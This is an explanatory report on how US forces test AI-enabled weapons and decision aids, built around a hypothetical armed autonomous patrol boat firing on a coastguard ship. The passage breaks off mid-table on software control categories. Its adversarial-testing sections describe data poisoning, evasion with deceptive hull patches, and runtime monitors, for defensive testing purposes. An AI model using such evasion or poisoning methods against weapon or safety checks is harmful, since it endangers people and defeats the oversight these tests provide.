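# Testing military AI before it is fielded, and telling intended behaviour from malfunction

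## What does it mean for a military AI system to behave as intended?

An AI-enabled military system is a weapon, vehicle or decision aid that relies partly on machine-learned software, which developers train on examples instead of writing rule by rule. Armed forces test such systems before fielding them, meaning before making them available for real operations. Good testing makes harmful behaviour that nobody ordered less likely but does not rule it out. When a system harms another state, that state has to decide whether the harm was an attack, an accident, or the result of using a weapon in a situation for which nobody had tested it. It may have to decide before it knows all the facts.

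Whether a military AI system behaves as intended depends on whose intentions are meant. Its designers, the commander who sent it out and the operator who switched it on may each have intended something different. A weapon can do exactly what its designers wanted and still hit something its commander would never have chosen.

### What the systems do by themselves

Much of the working vocabulary comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without ...". This includes weapons that a supervisor can override.

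The Israeli Harpy drone is an old example of an autonomous weapon, and its manufacturer openly acknowledges that it is one. According to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, the Harpy in autonomous mode circles over an area for up to nine hours, compares the signals it picks up with a library of enemy radars, and homes in and attacks when it finds a match. None of this requires machine learning, and the directive's definition does not mention it.

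A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has chosen. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 drone raid on airfields deep inside Russia, fits this definition even though the drones had a lot of autonomy. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, while the drones could correct their course after losing the radio link, recognise and rank targets by onboard vision, and detonate on impact.

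The line between the two categories is blurry in places. Under the directive, a particular flotilla is a specific target group, whereas a general class of targets, such as one model of tank, is not. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and the directive does not make clear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one.

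The same drone can be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on how its owner runs it, so the hardware doesn't settle which it is. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to fly a whole mission under a supervisor who can step in, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each engagement. Outsiders can argue for years about whether a system acted autonomously. A 2021 UN report said the Turkish Kargu-2 drone was used in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes.

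Decision aids merge sensor feeds and propose targets without firing weapons themselves, and people decide whether to strike. The main American example is the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in 2026, describes it as software for intelligence and targeting, which the Pentagon made a formal programme of record in March of that year. The directive covers only weapon systems. CSIS wants to change this by counting any software that can select and engage targets without a human as an autonomous weapon, whether or not it sits inside a munition. The proposal makes sense as safety policy, since a false entry on a target list can kill the same people as a false lock by a missile's seeker. The two cases still differ when judging intent, because a person who approved a strike gave a real order and was mistaken about the target.

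These definitions may not last, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary in response about the risks of any revision that speeds up fielding or shortens testing.

Other governments use similar words, but they have not put them in a treaty. A December 2025 draft by the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a human set the target's parameters beforehand. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a defining text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Turkey said, according to a United Nations transcript,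 that it reads the agreed characterization as merely descriptive. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports from Geneva that a review conference two months after the agreement failed to open treaty negotiations.

### Failure and unintended engagement

The directive defines failure as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform as intended or designed. The causes it lists include malfunctions and coding errors, but also human error, faulty interaction between operator and machine, degraded communications, enemy hacking, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, decoys, spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals) and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Some of these causes were already in the 2012 version, which a Federation of American Scientists notice quotes as mentioning human error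 and cyber attacks.

The word "perceived" makes the directive's definition of failure broader still, because it includes cases where an operator wrongly believes that a weapon has stopped responding.

The directive's broad definition of failure suits its purpose, which is to make weapons safe enough to field. A safety engineer wants to reduce both jamming problems and coding errors. The directive adds that minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still accomplishing the mission, not reaching the lowest possible risk by never firing. But the same breadth makes the word "failure" almost useless to a foreign government trying to interpret an attack. The statement "our system failed" would be true if the software crashed, a tired operator pressed the wrong key, or a hacker took over the controls.

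The directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. This includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Many failures never lead to an unintended engagement. For example, a drone that loses power and drops into the sea has failed but harmed nobody. The definition depends on what commanders or operators intended, which a victim cannot observe.

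### Four explanations for one incident

Suppose State A and State B are at peace but both claim a narrow, busy strait. A patrols the strait with an armed, uncrewed boat that, once activated, can select and engage targets on its own. The boat fires on one of B's coastguard ships.

The incident is invented, but the technology is plausible. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists a Chinese patrol ship, the JARI-USV-A, among systems that developers have already demonstrated, and Just Security mentions an American project to build autonomous armed jet skis.

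Four explanations would fit what happened.

| Explanation | What happened in the strait | What A chose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered or designed | An officer ordered the shots, or A gave the boat instructions meant to produce them | To use the boat, and to fire |
| Malfunction | The boat was operating in conditions for which A had tested it, but departed from its design | To use the boat |
| Out-of-conditions use | A sent the boat into conditions for which it had no test results, and the boat took the ship for something else | To use the boat, and to run the risk |
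| Third-party interference | An outsider hacked the boat or fed it false signals | To use the boat, with whatever protection it had |

In this report, a fault counts as a malfunction only if it occurs under tested conditions. These are the environments, targets, missions and enemy tactics for which somebody has measured the system's performance.

Use outside the tested conditions is hard to classify because it is partly deliberate. Suppose A tested the boat on the open sea, then used it in a strait full of ferries and fishing boats. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, argues against autonomous weapons in ground combat but grants that they may work in uncluttered settings such as open ocean. The strait is not such a setting. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn of what engineers call brittleness, meaning that a model's performance can fall off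 quickly outside its training data, sometimes because of differences that a human would think irrelevant. For example, a targeting model trained in forests might misidentify vehicles in a desert. They add that developers who keep tuning a system for one test environment can make it worse in others, including environments that were in the training data but never in the field tests.

A decided to send the boat, but nobody at A decided to shoot at the coastguard, so neither "accident" nor "attack" describes the result accurately. How badly A behaved depends on what its officers knew. A commander who had read the test report and sent the boat anyway knowingly risked other people's lives. If the commander never received the report, his organisation had taken that risk for him. The directive requires American commanders to use such weapons in a manner consistent with their design and testing, so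 in the US case at least, using one outside the conditions it was designed and tested for would usually mean that somebody had ignored policy.

Conditions can also change while a boat is at sea. Fog or the arrival of a fishing fleet can put the boat outside its tested conditions even though nobody sent it there. If A notices and leaves the boat on station, the use becomes deliberate. If A does not notice, the case falls between malfunction and out-of-conditions use, and it is sensible to ask whether A was watching for such changes. Under the directive, a monitoring regime should be in place before fielding, to detect changes in environment, data and use.

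Interference also overlaps with the other explanations. Jamming may put a boat in conditions it was not tested for, and the boat's owner is partly at fault if its security is weak. B could be the interfering party if the coastguard ship was jamming at the time.

### Two cases that strain the scheme

Imagine that A's specification requires the boat to treat as hostile any vessel that comes within 500 metres at more than 20 knots and does not answer the radio. The coastguard ship meets all these conditions because its captain approaches vessels that way for inspection, so the boat fires. Nothing broke, nobody interfered, and A had tested the boat in these conditions. Engineers separate verification, which checks that a system matches its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification fits the real task. This boat would pass verification, but somebody got the validation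 wrong, because the specification classes a coastguard inspection as hostile.

The case belongs under "ordered or designed" because no other category appears to fit, though that may seem harsh if nobody at A ever thought about coastguard ships.

People at A wrote and approved the rule, and the boat will apply it again to the next coastguard ship, so B has more to fear from it than from a random fault. Still, A chose a rule and overlooked one of its results, which is different from ordering fire on a particular ship. It is fair to call that result an oversight if A withdraws the rule after the incident, but it becomes policy if A keeps the rule.

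A machine-learned component may follow a bad rule that nobody can find written down. Developers make such a component by running a learning algorithm over training data. If every fast-approaching vessel in the data is an attacker, the model may learn to treat any fast-approaching vessel as an attacker, even though nobody wrote that rule.

The other hard case involves two autonomous systems, A's boat and an armed escort for B's coastguard ship. A's boat fires warning shots, as its instructions allow. B's escort classifies them as an attack and shoots back, as its instructions require. A's boat then defends itself, and its shots go towards the coastguard ship. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe half of this sequence as a risk, not as something that has happened. In their example, an AI system on border patrol mistakes warning shots for hostile fire and starts or recommends return fire.

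Each navy could check its own logs and find that its boat had responded correctly to the other side's provocation. Both governments could then sincerely blame each other. Examining either boat alone will not explain the exchange, because the interaction between the two caused it.

Strictly speaking, this is out-of-conditions use on both sides, because tested conditions include enemy tactics and A is unlikely to have had B's real software to test against. That classification is a little odd, since more testing by A alone could not fully solve the problem. The directive calls for tests against adaptive adversaries and for analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", but a stand-in for B's escort on a test range is only as accurate as A's guess about how the escort works.

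### What A knows and what B can see

In the simple version, with one boat and one coastguard ship, A knows what orders it gave, which software the boat was running, whether an operator was supervising, and what the tests covered. It can try to recover the boat's logs, but it may still not know on the first day why the boat fired. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that the models in such weapons are partly opaque, so investigators may be unable to reconstruct with high confidence why a decision was made. The government in A's capital also depends on what its local commander chooses to report.

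B has its radar tracks, radio recordings, some video, the damage, and whatever the boat did next, but it cannot see the orders, logs or test reports. It cannot even tell whether a person fired, because the same boat could run under remote control one day and on its own the next. Reading A's published policy would not settle that either, since a foreign navy could misread rules that even an officer in the department concerned can get wrong. In 2021 a US Army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements said that Pentagon policy required a human in the decision to engage, but CSIS pointed out that it contained no such requirement.

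Yet B's best response depends on which explanation is true. If A ordered the shots, more may follow, and B has reason to answer firmly. If the boat malfunctioned, shooting back would punish A for an accident and might start a fight that neither government wants, so B would do better to demand that A withdraw the boats and pay for the damage. If A used the boat outside its intended conditions, the right response is somewhere in between, because B has a grievance about A's recklessness but no evidence that A planned to attack. If an outsider caused the incident, it may have been trying to provoke B into retaliating against A.

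A has a motive to call the incident a malfunction whether or not it was one. B knows this, so A's claim alone will not persuade B.

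## How are AI-enabled military systems tested before they are fielded?

A fault counts as a malfunction only if it occurs under conditions that were tested, so whether State A can honestly call its boat's shots a malfunction depends on what A tested. We assume that A follows American practice, because the United States publishes detailed guidance on testing.

The main document is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a handbook for government teams that test systems during development. It also summarises four frameworks from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). These cover the model by itself, its integration with other components, its use by people, and the whole system's performance in realistic missions. The department's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the rules for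 operational testing, in which ordinary users try a system in conditions close to combat. A second handbook, the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers machines that act physically without continuous human control, such as A's boat. Guidebooks carry less weight than manuals. In slides for testers, CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, says that manuals set out procedures for what the department requires and guidebooks explain how to do it.

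The AI guidebook begins by acknowledging that testers can no longer test many AI components comprehensively. With a conventional aircraft, engineers fly a limited number of test points and use physics to fill in the gaps. They also know to expect trouble near the speed of sound, where handling changes abruptly. No comparable theory predicts where a learned model's output will change abruptly. If A's boat recognises a ferry at 800 metres and again at 1,000 metres, it may still misidentify it at 900.

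### Writing requirements that somebody can test

Testers check that each draft requirement names its conditions, gives a measurable result, and calls for a test that the programme can afford. A's navy, for example, wants a boat that never fires on innocent vessels. Testers cannot test this, because it does not define "innocent" and no number of trials could confirm "never". A usable requirement might be that by day, in waves below two metres, the boat identifies a marked coastguard ship before the two are within 1,000 metres of each other.

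The autonomy guidebook shows how easily requirements go wrong, using the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a tool without bumping into anything. Engineers with no background in autonomy write that the arm shall not contact objects, and also that it shall grasp the tool, which is an object. They then try to fix the contradiction by listing objects to avoid, but the list can't include everything that might turn up. Other teams delete the behaviour from the requirements as untestable, so the designer has to guess what the arm should do. A requirement such as "detects targets as well as humans" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the best human or the average one, on a good day or a bad one.

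A careful review catches contradictions and vague wording with very little effort, but it cannot catch a situation that nobody on the team has imagined. People also leave assumptions out of written plans because other people can fill them in. A human gunner may not need a written reminder that coastguards sometimes approach fast to inspect a ship, but the boat's designers do.

### Checking the training data

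The boat's recognition model learns from recordings of ships. Testers check whether the labels are right, whether the recordings cover the intended mission, and whether anyone has tampered with them (data poisoning). Developers can help by supplying a data card, a short record of where the data came from, when and why they were collected, how they were processed, and their known limits. If A's data card showed that every recording came from the open sea, a tester could object to sending the boat into the strait long before it went there, and catching the fault then would cost less than at any later stage.

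Collecting more data does not always help. The AI guidebook mentions "giraffing", in which a model detects giraffes in pictures that contain none because its training pictures had too many giraffes. A boat trained mostly on examples of attackers may likewise detect attackers that aren't there. Training data that matches real-world proportions can be just as bad, because attacks are rare and the model would have few to learn from.

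Developers often fill such gaps with synthetic data, such as computer-generated scenes. Testers can compare these with real recordings statistically, for example by using principal components analysis to find the main ways each set varies. A large mismatch suggests that the synthetic scenes are flawed, but a good match is only mildly reassuring, because developers and operators usually don't know in advance which relationships in the data the model will rely on.

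Testers also lack a good measure of how closely a data set resembles the place where the system will work, so they mostly rely on expert judgement. Pentagon policy requires programmes to verify and accredit their training data, but the department had not issued official guidance on how to comply when the AI guidebook came out in February 2025.

### Testing the model on held-out data

Developers split their data before training. They train the model on one part, use a second to guide adjustments, and typically hold back 10 to 30 percent as test data until training ends. The operational-testing manual adds an independent test set that developers never receive, because they would tune the system to any test they kept seeing, perhaps without meaning to. This set must share no items with the others and should include examples from outside the range of the training data.

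The simplest score is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. It can badly mislead when one kind of case is rare. Suppose A shows its model 10,000 vessels, of which 100 are hostile.

| | Model flags as hostile | Model does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hostile vessels | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 harmless vessels | 198 | 9,702 |

The model is right 9,792 times, so its accuracy is 97.9 percent. Its recall, the share of hostile vessels that it flags, is 90 percent. But its precision, the share of flagged vessels that are hostile, is 90 out of 288, or about 31 percent, so more than two thirds of the vessels it flags are harmless. A model that never flagged anything would have a higher accuracy, 99 percent, while missing every hostile vessel.

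The military has to decide which errors matter most and tell the people who train the model. The AI guidebook gives the example of a chemical-attack detector whose makers are rewarded for catching attacks. Training then pushes the detector towards raising the alarm, possibly so often that troops can't use it. If A's contractor earned a bonus for recall alone, it would have reason to deliver a boat that is too quick to fire. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, also warns that a component's technical scores may not correlate directly with performance in operations.

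Average scores reveal little about the worst errors, so testers run automated searches that alter an input step by step, using each result to choose the next change, until the model fails. They can also add small disturbances to normal inputs and check whether the answer changes. Sensitivity to small changes also makes faults hard to reproduce, because nobody can recreate the exact light, spray and camera angle of an earlier run. If A later tried to repeat the coastguard incident and the boat behaved perfectly, something could still have gone wrong the first time.

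For some networks, formal methods can go beyond testing a sample of inputs and prove that no input within a stated range leads to a particular dangerous output. One tool, Neurify, verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, which is large enough for some safety-critical uses but orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model. Each proof also covers only the specified property.

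Testing on held-out data is a good way to catch a model that has memorised its training examples, but it often misses a bad rule that works in every data set. A model that had learned the rule about fast-approaching vessels could still score very well. Testers might find the rule by changing only the speed of a harmless vessel, but they would first have to suspect it.

Testers may not have the model to experiment on. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) points out that many academic test methods are poorly suited to defence programmes because one organisation develops the system and another tests it. Contractors may regard their data and models as trade secrets. The operational-testing manual therefore makes programme managers responsible for getting testers access to the training data and technical specifications,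 which in practice means writing that access into the contract.

### Simulation

No navy can stage thousands of near-collisions with real ferries, so A would test the boat's software in a simulated strait. American testers often combine real equipment with simulation in "live, virtual and constructive" testing. For example, a real boat might meet a simulated coastguard ship controlled by a person, surrounded by fishing boats that exist only as computer models. Testers can vary the traffic, weather and radio delays, and count how often the boat does something dangerous.

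Simulation is the best stage for finding rare combinations, such as fog, a crossing ferry and a lost radio link. But the simulator contains only what somebody put into it, and learned models may respond to details that people and ordinary software ignore. If the simulated waves reflect light a little too regularly, a human trainee would not care, but the model might perform much better or worse than it would at sea. Small timing errors can matter as well. The most faithful simulations run the system's actual software in real time on realistic sensor inputs, which is expensive. According to the 2025 guidebook, the CDAO considered simulations not yet ready for realistic mission testing of AI, and thought that even those the Pentagon had accredited for conventional systems would probably need accrediting again.

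Testers can also try the software on cheaper stand-ins before risking the real craft. For aircraft, the autonomy guidebook describes starting with simulated physics, then moving to a small drone, the X-62A (a fighter used as a flying test bed), and finally the intended aircraft. A could use a cheap motorboat in the same way, though it would handle differently from the real craft and carry its cameras at a different height.

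### Connecting the model to sensors and weapons

A model that passes every test on its own can fail once engineers connect it to a radar, an engine and a gun. The CDAO recommends finishing the stand-alone tests, then adding components a few at a time and testing after each step, so engineers can tell which addition caused a problem. They check whether messages arrive on time and in the right format, and whether the model's performance has changed since the last step.

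The faults at this stage are often ordinary. An underwater communications array may interfere with the sonar. A dirty camera lens may cause errors in a model trained on clean images. Engineers may also have to compress a model to fit the boat's computer, which can change how it behaves. The operational-testing manual therefore tells testers to consider the effects of compression.

Some designs include runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks the learned model as it runs and hands control to a simpler backup if the model appears unreliable. On A's boat, the backup might hold fire and move away. This can prevent many disasters, but testers must also show that the monitor detects problems in time, that the switch works while the boat is moving, and that the backup can handle the situation in which it takes over.

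Integration tests can uncover faults that appear only when components work together. They will not show how an AI-enabled boat interacts with another navy's autonomous escort unless the navy testing the boat has one of those escorts.

### Trials on the water

Developmental testing includes all the stages described so far and ends with trials on a range, where engineers compare the finished craft with its specification. They measure how far away it can detect other vessels, how well it avoids them, and whether an operator can shut it down when it misbehaves.

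During a US Navy test off California in July 2025, a software glitch stalled a drone boat made by the American company Saronic. While officials were trying to fix it, a drone boat made by Saronic's rival BlackSea hit the stalled boat's starboard side, jumped over the deck and landed back in the water, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the collision as apparently the first high-profile accident of its kind.

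Weeks earlier, an accident involving another BlackSea boat had thrown the captain of a support vessel into the water. A passage from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, posted on the blog Isegoria as *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), describes a June 2025 test that may be the one where this happened. Support vessels towed the drones out with their engines in neutral and their autonomy mode off. Nobody was supposed to enable the autonomy software until the boats were far enough out to sea.

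Trials exist to find such faults while only friendly ships are nearby, so these accidents do not prove that testing failed. They do show that the boats can still fail at a late stage to do something as basic as avoid a stationary boat. The Navy was already buying them and had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens a month, according to Jeans, the Reuters reporter.

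The reported response to the crashes mostly concerned management. DroneXL's *US Navy drone boat program faces crashes* (2025) mentions leadership dismissals and Pentagon scrutiny of the Navy's acquisition programme. L3Harris, which makes autonomous control software, told Reuters that it stood behind its product's safety. The Independent reported that a Pentagon spokesperson called the tests part of a "competitive and iterative approach". None of this was a technical repair. To reassure its neighbours, a navy would have to explain what it changed in the software and whether the boats then passed the same test.

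CNAS argues that test safety rules should reflect the lower risk to human life on uncrewed craft, which would make trials more efficient. That is sensible for the boat itself, but people on crewed support vessels are still at risk, and the captain who went overboard was on one of these.

### Operational testing with real crews

Developmental testers check whether the boat meets its specification, while operational testers check whether ordinary sailors can carry out a mission with it in realistic conditions against a simulated enemy. Under the manual, operational testers assess the system's accuracy and how often it does things nobody asked it to do. They also assess whether users can predict its actions, including when it leaves the conditions its makers expected it to work in, and whether users can recognise and stop unexpected behaviour.

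The CDAO wants testers to judge training on representative personnel, not on engineers, contractors or "golden" crews. An engineer who helped build A's boat knows that glare confuses its camera, but a 20-year-old sailor on a night shift may not know this and may trust the screen.

A crew should trust the boat as much as its performance warrants, which testers call calibration. To check this, testers can ask sailors to predict what the boat will do next and compare the predictions with what happens. They can also introduce a fault and time how long the crew takes to step in. These trials should include quiet hours as well as busy ones, because a person watching a boat that nearly always works properly will eventually stop paying attention. The CDAO also recommends free play, in which participants act without a script, because odd behaviour often comes from interactions that no script included.

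Operational tests are the most likely to catch a confusing display or an unrealistic plan for supervising several boats at once. They are also slow and expensive, so testers can run only a limited number, and a good result may have a bad cause. Suppose the boat holds fire during a trial because its radar briefly lost the coastguard ship, not because the model recognised it. Testers would still record a success. They need instruments inside the software to see why the boat acted as it did, and developers have to plan for those instruments early.

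### Cyber and adversarial testing

An enemy will look for a system's weaknesses, so testers have to look for them too. The manual requires survivability tests to cover data poisoning, evasion (fooling the system with deceptive inputs), extraction (pulling information out of it) and interrogation (questioning it to learn how it works). Some evasion attacks are physical. For example, certain patches or camouflage on a hull can make an image-recognition model misidentify a ship that a sailor would easily identify.

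Testers measure how much disturbance it takes to mislead the boat, what the boat does next, and whether anyone notices. On a crewed ship, an officer may doubt a position report that puts the ship on dry land. The autonomy guidebook notes that an autonomous system may lack this human check, so it has to detect more deceptions by itself.

The CDAO advises teams to start with a threat model, a description of likely attackers and the failures they could cause. This makes the work manageable, but the results depend on what A knows about its enemies. If a test finds no problems, it means that the attackers A used in the test did not get in with the methods they knew. Guidance in this area is still growing. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reported that in March 2026 the Pentagon issued a manual on cyber testing during development.

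### Monitoring and retesting after updates

Conditions will change after A fields the boat. For example, fishing fleets move with the seasons, and rivals repaint their ships. Such changes can make the system perform worse even if its software stays the same, which engineers call drift. To detect it, they compare recent sensor inputs with the training data and look for growing differences. The manual calls for a monitoring plan and criteria that trigger new tests. It also says test organisations should support alert systems and ways to return to an earlier software version if a problem appears.

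An update can introduce new faults while fixing old ones. If A retrains the model to recognise fishing boats, it also has to retest it on coastguard ships, and in principle it may need to repeat the data checks, simulation and trials. For this reason, the AI guidebook advises programmes to keep test teams and equipment that they would once have given up after fielding. The CDAO also suggests fielding in phases, for example with selected users first.

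Monitoring works well against gradual change but is much weaker against surprises, because the incident itself may be the first sign of a problem.

### What the National Academies found missing

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), part of a study of the US Department of the Air Force, identified continuous retesting as the department's weak point. For about 70 years the service had kept developmental and operational testing separate. Aircraft went to squadrons if they passed operational tests and back to the developers if they failed. The committee concluded that this division had worked well for most weapons but fails for AI, because models will certainly meet conditions absent from their training data and will need regular retraining.

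The Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for acquiring, testing and sustaining AI. The few examples the committee knew of, such as Project Maven, were capabilities the service had added to large programmes after fielding, outside the normal acquisition process. One speaker told the committee, "We are not classically trained to do this".

The Air Force also lacked suitable equipment. Makers of self-driving cars collect data from their fleets, retrain their models and send out new versions. Some record the moments when the human driver and the AI disagree, which are especially useful for training. Commercial tools for collecting data and updating models often assume a fast, permanent connection to a data centre, which a forward air base may not have in a war. The committee knew of no off-the-shelf product that met the Air Force's needs, and recommended that the service's senior official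 for AI testing set priorities and work with suppliers.

The Pentagon has since issued the operational-testing manual, the two guidebooks and the cyber manual, so its testers have far more written guidance than in 2023. Test facilities seem to have lagged behind. In September 2025 the autonomy guidebook still described test infrastructure as outdated and realistic simulation tools as undeveloped or at an early stage. Most of the few facilities for testing autonomy had each been developed around a single project, which makes duplication likely.

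### Assurance cases and readiness levels

All these stages leave A with many reports, and somebody has to decide what they show together. One way to do this is to build an assurance case, a structured argument from evidence to a claim about safety. Its writers state the claim and the conditions in which it should hold, split the claim into smaller ones, and attach evidence to each. They often draw the result as a diagram, and NASA has developed software for the purpose.

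Suppose A wants to claim that in the strait, by day and in clear weather, its boat will not fire on a marked coastguard ship that is behaving peacefully. Part of the case might look like this.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises marked coastguard ships | Results on the independent test set | All the test images come from the open sea |
| When the model is unsure, the monitor holds fire | Simulated approaches, then trials on the water | The model is sometimes wrong but confident, so the monitor does nothing |
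| An operator can stop an engagement in time | Trials with ordinary crews and a slow radio link | An enemy jams the link |
| The boat runs the software that A tested | Version checks before each patrol | A technician installs an update at sea |

The test results in the first row do not support a claim about the strait, however good they are. A can collect new images there or limit its claim to the open sea. If it limits the claim but sends the boat to the strait anyway, its own file will show that it knew it was going beyond the tested conditions.

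The quality of an assurance case depends on how well other people challenge it, because its writers naturally look for evidence in their favour. The autonomy guidebook acknowledges that overall confidence is difficult to judge when parts of the argument are subjective. Even so, reviewers can spot a wrong assumption more easily in a table than in long test reports.

A readiness level summarises the same information in one number. Engineers commonly rate a technology from one, for basic principles, to nine, for a system that has worked in real missions. Major US defence programmes must undergo a technology readiness assessment, and if only AI can do the job, the model counts as a critical technology that assessors must examine. Proposals for AI readiness levels would adapt the scale to learned software, so that a model might move up as it passed data checks, held-out tests, simulation, integration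 and trials with crews.

A learned model's rating can also fall. A proven engine design stays proven for a long time, but A's model could lose its rating after one retraining or a move to different waters. A useful rating would therefore have to include the software version and the tested conditions. The boat might be at level eight on the open sea but level four in the strait, and a single number would hide this difference, which matters to the coastguard.

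### Language models as decision aids

Now suppose that A's headquarters uses a large language model to summarise reports from the strait and suggest responses. The boat's model answers a narrow question, so a tester can compare its answer with the truth. A language model writes free text, and several summaries of the same reports may all be acceptable. Officers can also ask it to do almost anything, including tasks it wasn't trained for, so testers have to find out which tasks it does reliably, and how reliably.

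Some existing test methods still apply. Testers can replace a word in a question with a synonym and check that the answer stays the same. The AI guidebook mentions this technique for language software in general. A's testers might also change only the nationality of the approaching ship to see whether the advice becomes more aggressive. They could also check each statement in a summary against the original reports and count those the model made up.

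The officers who use the aid also need testing, because people tend to trust automated advice too much or too little, and this varies from person to person. A reasonable trial would give some officers the aid and others only the raw reports, and would include cases where the aid gives a wrong answer with high confidence. The most useful result would be how often the officers noticed these errors.

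The official documents give little guidance on this. The operational-testing manual excludes generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, until test procedures mature, although it lists hallucinations among the hazards that test plans must consider. The autonomy guidebook leaves out decision aids that do not act physically. The AI guidebook says generative AI testing is still at an early stage and leaves fuller treatment to a later edition. As of 2025, a team testing A's language model would therefore have had much less guidance than the team testing A's boat.

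## How safe must a system be, and can tests show that it is?

Suppose A has finished testing its boat and must decide whether the boat is safe enough to field. An armed boat always carries some risk, so A needs a limit on the risk it will accept and evidence that the boat's risk is below that limit.

### The American risk matrix

American programmes use the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard that engineers call MIL-STD-882E. It applies to all kinds of military equipment and treats risk as a combination of how bad an accident could be and how likely it is. The 2012 edition, with one amendment, appears to be still in force. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E*, a set of Pentagon slides, that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, but a new edition was still only planned. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a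 safety supplement dated 1 May, still refers to 882E.

Engineers first put each possible accident into one of four severity categories.

| Severity | The accident could cause any of these |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, at least three people in hospital, reversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million |
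| Marginal | An injury that costs at least one working day, moderate environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | A lesser injury, minimal environmental damage, or a smaller loss |

They then choose a probability level. The binding definitions of these levels are in words. "Remote", for example, means unlikely but possible in the life of an item. An appendix gives example numbers. Programmes don't have to adopt them, but they must document whatever numbers they use. Severity and probability together determine the risk level.

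| Probability | Example number | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Less than 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

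The "remote" level is so wide that an accident with a probability of 1 in 2,000 gets the same rating as one with a probability of 1 in 900,000. The committee that chose the numbers had too few levels to go down in steps of ten, so it jumped from one in a thousand to one in a million, a figure that came from munitions work.

### Where the patrol boat falls

A wrongful shot at a coastguard ship could kill somebody, so its severity is catastrophic, the highest category. A shot that kills one sailor is therefore in the same category as a shot that starts a war, and the matrix doesn't account for diplomatic consequences. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) describes a September 2023 amendment that added civilian harm to the standard. But the amendment's definition refers to military operations "during the conduct of hostilities", and A and B are at peace.

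An accident's probability level depends on the unit over which it is measured, such as a decision or a year. Suppose each boat's software decides 50 times a day whether a nearby vessel is a target, and the right answer is nearly always no. Suppose also that it wrongly decides to fire once in 100,000 decisions. Measured per decision, the accident is remote and the risk is serious. But one boat makes 18,250 decisions a year, so it has about a 17 percent chance of at least one wrongful shot in that time, which makes the accident frequent and the risk high.

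Both calculations are correct, and the Department of Defense standard allows either. Its appendix mentions counting by missile firings, flight hours, years of service or the life of one item. A manager who wants to avoid the highest rating has a reason to count per decision. Counting per year is more informative for B, whose coastguard has to share the strait with the boat every day.

### How much control the software has

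So far A has assumed an error rate. The standard warns that the failure probability of a software function is hard to determine and "cannot be based on historical data", because most software is specific to one application. Engineers therefore also classify software by how much control it has over dangerous equipment, and use this classification and the severity to decide how much checking the software needs.

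| Software control category | A likely example in A's navy | Checking required if an accident could be catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nobody can step in before an accident | A boat firing without a radio link | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety tests |
| Semi-autonomous: an independent safeguard has time to act | A boat with a supervisor who can stop it | The same |
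| Redundant fault tolerant: somebody or something else must complete the command, and there are several independent backups | A boat whose gun needs an officer's approval and has separate safety locks | The same, without the code analysis |
| Influential: the software informs decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | A language model that summarises reports | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety tests |
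| No safety impact | A program that orders paint | None |

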